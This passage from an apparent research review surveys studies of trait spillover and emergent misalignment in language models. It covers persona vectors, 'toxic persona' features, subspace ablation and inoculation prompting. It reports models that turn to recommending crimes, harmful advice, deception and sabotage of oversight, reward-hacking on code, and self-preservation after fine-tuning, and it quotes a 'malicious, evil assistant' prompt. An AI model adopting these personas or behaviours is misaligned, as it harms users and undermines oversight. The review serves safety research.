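3. **Weights.** One copy of the model learns from the answers that follow the value and another from those that oppose it. The vector is the difference between their weights.
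4. **Persona vector.** This is the usual difference between average activations.
5. **Gradient.** For each pair of answers, calculus gives the direction in which the activations would have to move to favour the better answer more strongly. The vector is the average of these directions.

The gradient method comes from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026). The paper reports a generally positive correlation between the predicted value changes and those that training produced, but warns of possible confounders.

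For each method, Liu and colleagues calculated the cosine between the vectors for A and B, and correlated these cosines with the generalisation scores across all pairs of different values. With descriptions, the Spearman correlation was only 0.05, so similar wording barely predicts whether two values will change together. Encoding example behaviour with the same encoder gave much better predictions. Persona vectors and gradients did best, with correlations of up to 0.45.

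A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 20% of the variation in ranks. No cosine measure could reach a correlation of 1, because cos(A, B) always equals cos(B, A), while training on A may raise B more than training on B raises A. To estimate how much this matters, the team averaged each table with its transpose and correlated the result with the original. The correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling.

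That ceiling is generous, because the calculation would give about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the effect of A on B were unrelated to the effect of B on A. Half of every average is the number it is supposed to predict. The ceiling also leaves out noise, since both tables come from the same training runs. Andy Liu's earlier pilot, *may research note*, estimated the noise by training Olmo 2 7B on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes, and repeating the training on different random splits of the data. The resulting tables correlated at about 0.8.

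In the pilot, persona vectors had a correlation of 0.32 with the side effects of training, while training a different model on the same prohibitions gave 0.63. The larger study also found that one model's side effects are a good guide to another's:

| Tables of side effects being compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Different models, same training method | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Different training methods, same or different models | 0.58 to 0.69 |
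| Best prediction from vectors | 0.45 |

A developer could therefore predict the side effects of training a 32B model much better by training a 7B model on the same data than by comparing persona vectors. With DPO, the tables for the two sizes of Olmo correlated at 0.93.

The table also shows that training Olmo 3 7B on the same values by DPO and by supervised fine-tuning produced side effects that correlated at only 0.65. The two methods used different data and started from slightly different versions of the model, and either difference could be responsible. Whatever the cause, a similarity measure that gives each pair of values the same score for both methods can't predict both sets of side effects perfectly.

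### Models agree about values more than the values predict training

Liu and colleagues also compared the persona-vector cosines between models. They made a 66 by 66 table of cosines for each of the eight combinations of model and training method. They then correlated the tables, a form of RSA with values as the items, and found an average correlation of 0.84. In a separate comparison with 266 values taken from real conversations with Claude, the tables for Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 8B correlated at 0.82.

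The same cosines predicted side effects at no more than 0.45, even though so many models share this arrangement. Agreement between models shows that the arrangement isn't an accident of one model's training, but not that it governs what happens when someone trains the model further.

The result doesn't seem to depend much on technical choices. Tables of cosines from different layers correlated at more than 0.9 on average, except for the last layer of the Qwen models. Building the persona vectors from the DPO training pairs instead of generic examples improved the predictions only slightly, but for gradients it made them worse. The team suggests that generic examples have a sharper contrast between following and opposing a value.

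All five methods compared the vectors using ordinary cosine similarity, so a better measure might still help. Sun and colleagues found that cosine similarity misses much of the information about which character is speaking, and they recommend projecting the activations onto directions learned for the task before comparing them. For spillover, researchers could learn those directions from some of the values and test them on the rest.

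### Do similar values make a sturdier persona?

An assistant usually has many values, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether a set of similar values produces a more stable character. They defined the coherence of a set as the average cosine between its members. For example, a set of three values with pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a coherence of 0.4.

Researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values and gave each resulting model scenarios that tested those values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values, as though the model had written it, and followed it with the user message "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to violate them.

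Coherence correlated with robustness at 0.43 when the team calculated it from persona vectors. When they used descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. With two other ways of scoring robustness, the correlations for persona vectors were 0.58 and 0.62. This evidence is useful because it concerns a whole profile of values, as a persona does, and because the test differed a lot from the material used to build the vectors.

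The correlation would probably be lower for sets of values that a developer might choose. The team took equal numbers of sets from four bands of coherence, so very coherent and very incoherent sets are over-represented. Coherent sets may also have been easier to learn, although the main score adjusts for how well each model followed its values before the interruption.

Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to divide the 266 values into four clusters, which they call attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. They then tested whether trained values in the same cluster had similar side effects. On this test, the clusters were 2.61 standard deviations better than random groupings of the same sizes, compared with 0.95 and 1.62 for two earlier classifications of values.

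However, the boundaries between clusters depend on the model. Clusters from Olmo and Qwen had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groups. Their underlying tables correlated at 0.82, so most values can be roughly as close to each other in one model as in another even when the clusters are quite different.

### Spillover between 24 traits

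The values Liu and colleagues studied are all desirable, at least in Anthropic's view. Hunter and colleagues studied cooperation, honesty and several styles of reasoning, but also undesirable traits such as power-seeking, narcissism and spitefulness. They used Qwen3.5 9B, its base version and Nvidia's 120B Nemotron 3 Super.

The researchers raised each of 24 traits in up to four ways: describing it in a system prompt, putting eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 examples, or using reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They ran each combination of trait, method and model once, for 240 runs in all, and discarded 24 that didn't raise the intended trait by much.

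A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for each trait, using test questions written for that trait. The team then converted each score s to log odds:

log odds = log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

This stretches the ends of the scale, much as the probit transformation does. A rise from 50 to 73 counts as 0.98, and a rise from 90 to 97 counts as 1.17. They then averaged over the questions and divided by the trait's standard deviation. The spillover S(A→B) is how much this number changes for trait B when they raise trait A. If trait B's average log odds rise by 1.2 and its standard deviation is 2, the spillover is 0.6.

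In the median run, the average spillover was 27% as large as the change in the intended trait. *PERSONA* reports a similar figure for steering. Its vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine similarity of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness. A cosine similarity of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that changing one trait will change the other 60% as much.

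Hunter and colleagues compared many ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Basis for the prediction | Spearman correlation with spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | about 0.35 |
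| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

As in Liu and colleagues' study, the best predictor of how training one trait changed a model's other traits was how the same training changed another model. Some of this agreement between models may come from the training data, because every model learned from the same examples. An example that shows cooperation also has a certain tone, length and level of confidence, and a model may learn those too. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on other models' answers without targeting any trait. Training on Qwen3 8B's answers moved Llama's traits towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. With Nemotron's answers, the correlation was 0.38, which could have been due to chance.

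System prompts are an easy substitute for training. A researcher can prompt a model to be narcissistic, for example, and test its other traits without access to its activations. The correlation with training was 0.58, higher than the 0.45 that Liu and colleagues got from their best persona vectors. The two figures come from different traits, models and tests, so this doesn't prove that prompting is the better method. Examples in the prompt were less reliable, with a correlation with fine-tuning of 0.67 in the base version of Qwen but only 0.16 in the instruction-tuned version.

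### Forecasts from psychology and from Claude

People who score low on honesty and humility tend to score high on narcissism. If models inherited such patterns from human text, we could use psychology to predict which traits will change together. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of research on human personality and had it produce a table predicting how training one trait would change others. The table is Claude's reconstruction rather than data from a single group of people, so some of the error in the predictions may come from Claude.

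The correlation of 0.32 is much lower than the result in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, where the median correlation between a model's arrangement of traits and people's was 0.8. A model can represent traits as related in the way people think they are and still not change in that way during training. The gap is another sign that a similarity table can be accurate without helping to predict behaviour after training.

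Cooperation was the most striking failure. Fine-tuning on it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, although cooperative people are usually agreeable and caring. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. The models may have learned something closer to going along with whatever the user wants, but the study doesn't establish this.

Training other harmless-looking traits also had worrying side effects. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. These increases occurred in all three models. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, since a developer might not think to check for spitefulness after training a model on virtue ethics.

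Many effects went only one way. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism barely changed honesty and humility. Cosine similarity can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. Effects were more symmetrical under reinforcement learning, where the reverse effect predicted spillover at 0.56 instead of 0.18, so the asymmetry seems to depend on the training method.

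Hunter and colleagues also gave Claude several theories to base its forecasts on, including the persona selection model. None did clearly better than giving Claude no theory. The persona selection model needs this kind of test, where Claude makes forecasts before seeing the results. The outcome doesn't rule out the theory, because Claude may have applied it badly. A more direct difficulty is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same trait had quite different side effects, which the theory doesn't explain.

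### Drift

Part of the spillover has nothing to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues call this part drift, and estimate it by averaging the effects of all the other traits:

predicted S(A→B) = average of S(C→B) over all trained traits C other than A and B

Suppose training on honesty, risk-taking and narcissism raises a model's tendency to claim sentience by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The prediction for training on cooperation is then 0.7. If the measured effect is 0.9, only 0.2 of it is specific to cooperation.

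This prediction uses no information about A, yet it correlates with the measured spillover at 0.58. In Qwen3.5 9B, the average run raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99.

As a check, the team fine-tuned each model on three sets of examples that weren't meant to teach any trait. In Qwen3.5 9B, this produced smaller changes in the same directions for these traits (0.15, 0.15 and −0.34). Across all the traits and models, the correlation between the changes and drift was 0.46.

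Qwen3.5 9B also drifts back towards its base version. Across traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and post-trained versions before any fine-tuning, and 0.72 after adjusting for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the character that post-training gave the assistant. Two copies of an assistant could therefore become more alike after training on unrelated traits, because both have lost some of the same character.

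Drift makes the other correlations harder to interpret. If every run raises claims of sentience and lowers care for the user, a second model with the same drift will predict the first one's changes well, even if the two have nothing in common in how particular traits affect one another. A stricter test would subtract the drift from every measurement and correlate each predictor with the remainder. Neither study reports its main correlations this way, so we don't know how high the correlation of 0.71, or those of 0.87 to 0.94 in Liu and colleagues' tables, would be without drift.

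The usual test puts persona vectors at a disadvantage, because drift affects trait B whatever the developer trains, while the cosine describes how A and B are related. Persona vectors may predict the part of spillover that depends on which trait was trained better than 0.45 suggests, but someone would have to check.

### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues used factor analysis to look for traits that rise and fall together. Factor analysis finds a few underlying scores that account for the correlations between many measurements, as a single fitness score might account for performance in several sports. For each model, they treated the 73 to 89 successful runs as a population of personas and compared them on 19 traits, after subtracting each method's average spillover.

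They found three factors, which together account for about half of the variance:

- One combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking. Sycophancy belongs here too.
- Another has agreeableness and care for users and animals at one end, and punitiveness and spitefulness at the other.
- The remaining factor combines honesty and humility, cooperation, and an ethics based on rules.

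The team compared each factor between models by taking the cosine between its lists of weights on the 19 traits. The cosine was at least 0.92 for every factor in every model, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled data. The number of factors is less certain. A standard statistical check supported three for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the team used just the fine-tuned models. Self-preservation didn't fit any of the three factors.

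Given these groups, a comparison of two personas should probably sample traits from each factor. Two assistants could match on cooperation and honesty but differ greatly in how much they care about the user. Everyday associations can also mislead, since flattery falls in the same group as power-seeking, which most people wouldn't expect.

### Why opposite traits needn't have opposite vectors

In the 24 copies of Qwen3 8B described earlier, no two traits shifted the activations in opposite directions, though we might expect caring and punitiveness to do so if a persona that becomes more caring also becomes less punitive. The lowest cosine between two activation shifts was 0.09, and removing the direction that all the copies shared didn't make opposite traits stand out.

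That shared direction resembles drift, but it can't be a return to the base model, because these copies started from it. Of six behavioural factors the team found in an earlier version of their data, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

This need not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that persona vectors predict side effects, because the studies measured different things. A persona vector contrasts answers that show a trait with answers that oppose it, so anything the two have in common cancels out. Hunter and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the original, so their shifts include everything that fine-tuning changed, such as style.

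Another difference is that Liu and colleagues took activations from answers that displayed the trait, whereas Hunter and colleagues used 50 neutral prompts. A model trained to acquire resources may have little reason to do so when a user asks for help with something ordinary. Its activations could then mostly reflect the tone it picked up from the training examples, while its disposition to acquire resources would appear only when there were resources to acquire.

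The studies also differ in what they counted as success. Liu and colleagues needed the cosines only to rank pairs of traits in roughly the same order as the spillovers. Suppose three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and spillovers of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. The Spearman correlation is 1, even though the third pair has a positive cosine and a negative spillover. Hunter and colleagues set a much stricter requirement by asking whether opposites in behaviour were also opposites in activation space.

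The studies also used different traits and models, and the activation experiment covered only one model. So their results are compatible. Contrast vectors partly predict which traits will change together, but the sign of a cosine between two fine-tuning shifts is a poor guide to whether the traits are opposed. A direct test could compute both kinds of vector for the same fine-tuned models and compare how well they predict the same spillovers.

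### Divergence and CKA remain untested

Neither study tried to predict spillover from the divergence between output distributions or from CKA. Apparently nobody has compared all three approaches on the same personas.

The closest evidence on output distributions is indirect. Liu and colleagues' embeddings of example behaviour, which use only text, predicted side effects better than descriptions but worse than activations. Hunter and colleagues' system prompts, which also require only the model's answers, predicted them well. But their predictor was the measured change in a trait's score, whereas a divergence measures only how far apart two personas' answers are.

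The difference matters because a divergence measures how far apart two sets of answers are, but not whether both traits moved the answers in the same direction. Suppose a neutral model says yes to a question 50% of the time. Prompting for trait A raises this to 70%, trait B raises it to 95%, and trait C leaves it at 50%. Judged by divergence, A is more like C (20 points apart) than B (25 points apart), even though A and B both push the model towards yes and C has no effect. Subtracting the neutral model's probabilities and comparing the changes would be a better way to predict spillover from answers.

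CKA has a similar problem. If each trait adds a constant vector to the activations for every prompt, CKA can't distinguish the traits at that layer, so it couldn't predict spillover. It might be more useful for choosing which model to use as a stand-in for another. Someone could use Liu and colleagues' tables to test whether pairs of models with a higher CKA also have more similar side effects, though the four base models give only six pairs.

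## Does a shared internal direction show that a misaligned persona has returned?

Emergent misalignment is an extreme form of spillover, and very different training examples can produce it. Training GPT-4o on insecure code has this effect, and so does training it on wrong advice about car maintenance, after which it starts recommending crimes. One possible explanation is that the two resulting models have acquired the same villainous persona. If that persona has a recognisable direction in the activations, a developer could look for that direction after later training to check whether the persona has returned.

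### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a direction with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ...

Here h is the activation, b is a constant vector, each d is a direction called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. A researcher can then read the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents. Unlike with a persona vector, the researcher doesn't have to name a trait in advance.

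The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and covered a middle layer of GPT-4o. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, then narrowed the list down:

1. Run the models on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and measure how much each feature's average strength changes.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most, and add each one in turn to the original model's activations while it writes.
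3. Keep the ten that produce the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten features is active on passages that quote morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

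The feature rose in every misaligned model the team examined, and the size of the rise perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. This is a correlation, and it looks slightly stronger than it is because the team had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the same models. Steering is better evidence because it shows that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimate each feature's contribution to a particular answer:

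contribution ≈ (strength above average) × (effect of one more unit on the answer's log probability)

A feature's contribution is its distance above average multiplied by its effect per unit, so a feature that is 3 units above average and adds 0.2 per unit contributes 0.6, while one that is 10 units above average but has no effect contributes nothing. Researchers took a model fine-tuned on false health information and compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 features whose contributions differed most included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose strength had changed most.

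The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's answers showed misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. In that case, the feature reflected a real disposition that the standard questions didn't detect. With 5% bad examples, we can't tell whether the model had a hidden disposition or a change too weak to affect its behavior.

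### Did the persona exist before the fine-tuning?

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from ordinary pre-training text, which suggests that the toxic persona was already in the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this more directly in Qwen2.5 14B. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then read it twice, once after being told that its author was reckless and once after being told that the author was cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected who the model took the author to be.

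Nadaf did this in four domains, including medicine and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each, which together define a subspace. The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if they are the same and about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, if they are random. The average overlap between domains was 0.51.

Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. If the subspace were the single direction (0, 0, 1), an activation of (3, 4, 2) would become (3, 4, 0). In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice.

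| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same fine-tuning, persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |
| Original model, random vector added | none |

This is the strongest causal evidence so far, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before any misaligned model existed and tested it in both directions against random controls. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The share of trained-topic answers that followed the bad examples fell from 90% to zero. The result therefore doesn't show whether the subspace carries misalignment in particular or the more general ability to portray a bad character. Removing the random subspace may also have disrupted the model less, because it had the same number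 of dimensions but probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

The timing of the removal mattered too. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. A persona may need this subspace to form but have other ways to express itself afterwards.

The experiment shows that the structure existed before the bad fine-tuning. It could have formed in either pre-training or post-training, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through both. Pre-training is a plausible origin, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evil vectors early in the pre-training of OLMo-3.

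In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that such features might come from. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on good advice. In all four models, the bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

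About a fifth of the 126 features selected for steering could make an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same list of strongly changed features almost never had this effect. How much a feature had changed didn't predict how well it steered the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's warning.

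Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the effective features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic political blogs. The models' training data is not public, so these documents may not have been in it. Even if they were, they may not have helped create the features they activate.

A rise in a persona feature is not enough to show that the assistant has adopted the persona. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But models trained on human-written documents for three of the features mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest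 that the synthetic examples work because they attach an existing persona to the assistant's role.

### Tone, character and the assistant role

The shared features may mark a tone rather than a character. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found some support for this in a second model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature that contributed most to this behaviour also contributed most to emergent misalignment. It responds to angry political commentary, and steering with it makes the model's answers provocative and extreme. It increased misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40. A developer who saw only that this feature had risen wouldn't know which of the two problems to expect.

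To check whether the persona subspace merely captured style, Nadaf built a second subspace from contrasts in how an answer was written. The two subspaces had an overlap of 0.18, compared with 0.51 between persona subspaces from different domains. The persona subspace therefore doesn't simply represent style, although the contrasts may not have covered a provocative tone. Other evidence points to something more like a character. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

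Another possibility is that the features show only that the model has stopped being the assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that bad advice weakens an "assistant persona" feature, which is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring the feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

However, many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI suppressed them in the original model. Leaving the assistant role seems to allow a misaligned persona to appear but not to be enough to produce one. This fits the difference Lu and colleagues found between demons and angels. Nadaf's subspace overlapped considerably with the assistant direction, at a mean cosine of 0.57, but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still reduced misalignment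 to zero.

### One misaligned persona or several?

Models fine-tuned on similar kinds of advice seem to share some internal components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, trained respectively on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. It ranked the attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, by how strongly they were linked to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model cut misalignment from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports.

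The directions no longer agree when the training data have a different format. Li and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3.1 32B. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised its misalignment to 15.3%.

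This doesn't have to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona feature both in models trained on code and in models trained on advice. Suppose the first number in a vector is the strength of the toxic persona, and fine-tuning shifts one model by (1, 3, 0) and another by (1, 0, 3). Both have gained the same amount of toxic persona, but the cosine between their shifts is only 1/10. A sparse autoencoder can pick out the shared part, while the cosine also depends on everything else that changed. The example doesn't explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse. The two teams also studied different models.

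Models that share one feature can still have different characters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from any single feature.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although their answers were often harmful too. The finance model recognised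 99% of its harmful answers as its own, compared with 14% for the insecure-code model.

Despite this, a linear probe for harmful behaviour trained on one model worked well on the others. Within each model, the direction for harmful behaviour was almost perpendicular to the direction for self-description. Two models that match on the harmful-behaviour direction would therefore share a tendency to cause harm, but could still describe themselves very differently. Weckauff and colleagues present this analysis of activations as preliminary.

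Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models instructed to be evil by a system prompt showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is good evidence against an evil persona that appears everywhere, but it is compatible with one that appears mainly in situations that resemble the training data, as in the model that gave bad advice about fishing trips but not road trips.

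### Features in other model families

The four models in Vetter and colleagues' study share categories of features, such as sarcasm and manipulation, but not the features themselves. Each model has its own autoencoder and its own coordinates, and the categories come from how people and language models explained the features.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fitted translations between the activations of four small models from different families, all fine-tuned on insecure code. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting how many of 115 ordinary questions received unrequested code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction lowered the count by 21 to 51, while subtracting random directions of the same length barely changed it in three of the four models.

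Translated directions also lowered the count by 13 to 46 in 6 of the 12 pairings, but random or perpendicular directions worked about as well in all six. Without these controls, Syed might have concluded that the families share a misalignment direction. The receiving model may instead have been sensitive to any disturbance. Unrequested code is also a narrow sign of misalignment, so the result might differ for threats or harmful advice. For now, a developer should probably look for the direction again in each new family.

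### Inoculation prompting and the persona's return

Inoculation prompting means instructing a model to behave badly during training so that it does so less afterwards. The prompt can be as blunt as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The persona selection model offers one explanation of why this might work. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious Assistant would give a certain bad answer with probability 0.5, and a helpful one with probability 0.005. After one such example, Bayes's rule raises the 1% to about 50%. If the model has been instructed to be malicious, both kinds of Assistant might give the bad answer with probability 0.5, and the estimate stays at 1%. In Nadaf's experiment, which did not run the training to the end, an inoculation prompt weakened the push towards broad misalignment in the first step, and a scrambled text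 of the same length had only about a tenth of that effect.

However, the inoculation prompt can still elicit the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports results for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B models fine-tuned on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The inoculated 7B models gave misaligned answers only 1.2% of the time without a system prompt, but 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt.

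The researchers tried 18 system prompts, from "You give bad advice" to "You are an advisor". They measured misalignment on eight questions with 50 answers each. On a separate set of questions, they recorded the activation just before the reply and computed its cosine similarity with the average activation over the inoculated training examples. Because the question sets are separate, shared question content can't produce a correlation between this similarity and misalignment. They ran a similar test on models that had learned to answer in capital letters. The table gives the Spearman correlations with how often each prompt brought the behaviour back. Text similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the inoculation prompt.

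| Behaviour and model | Layer | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 32 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 27 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 47 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger one has 48, so the best layers for capital letters are close to the output, while those for misalignment are farther from it. Text similarity worked especially badly for capital letters, probably because a prompt like "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the inoculation prompt but means the opposite.

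These correlations are high, but each comes from about 20 prompts in one model family, and one of the prompts is the inoculation prompt. Some of the others would encourage bad behaviour in any model. Subtracting the original model's misalignment rate under each prompt would show how much of the correlation depends on the training. The researchers also didn't change the activations to test whether the behaviour would change too, so the similarity may predict the persona's return without causing it.

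Nadaf ran a more causal test on a model whose weights had been edited to delete the persona subspace after misaligned fine-tuning. Adding the persona direction back to the activations restored the preference for misaligned answers as strongly as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the directions that the edit was meant to remove. The edit had left the disposition in place, and a developer who checked only that the weights had changed would have missed it.
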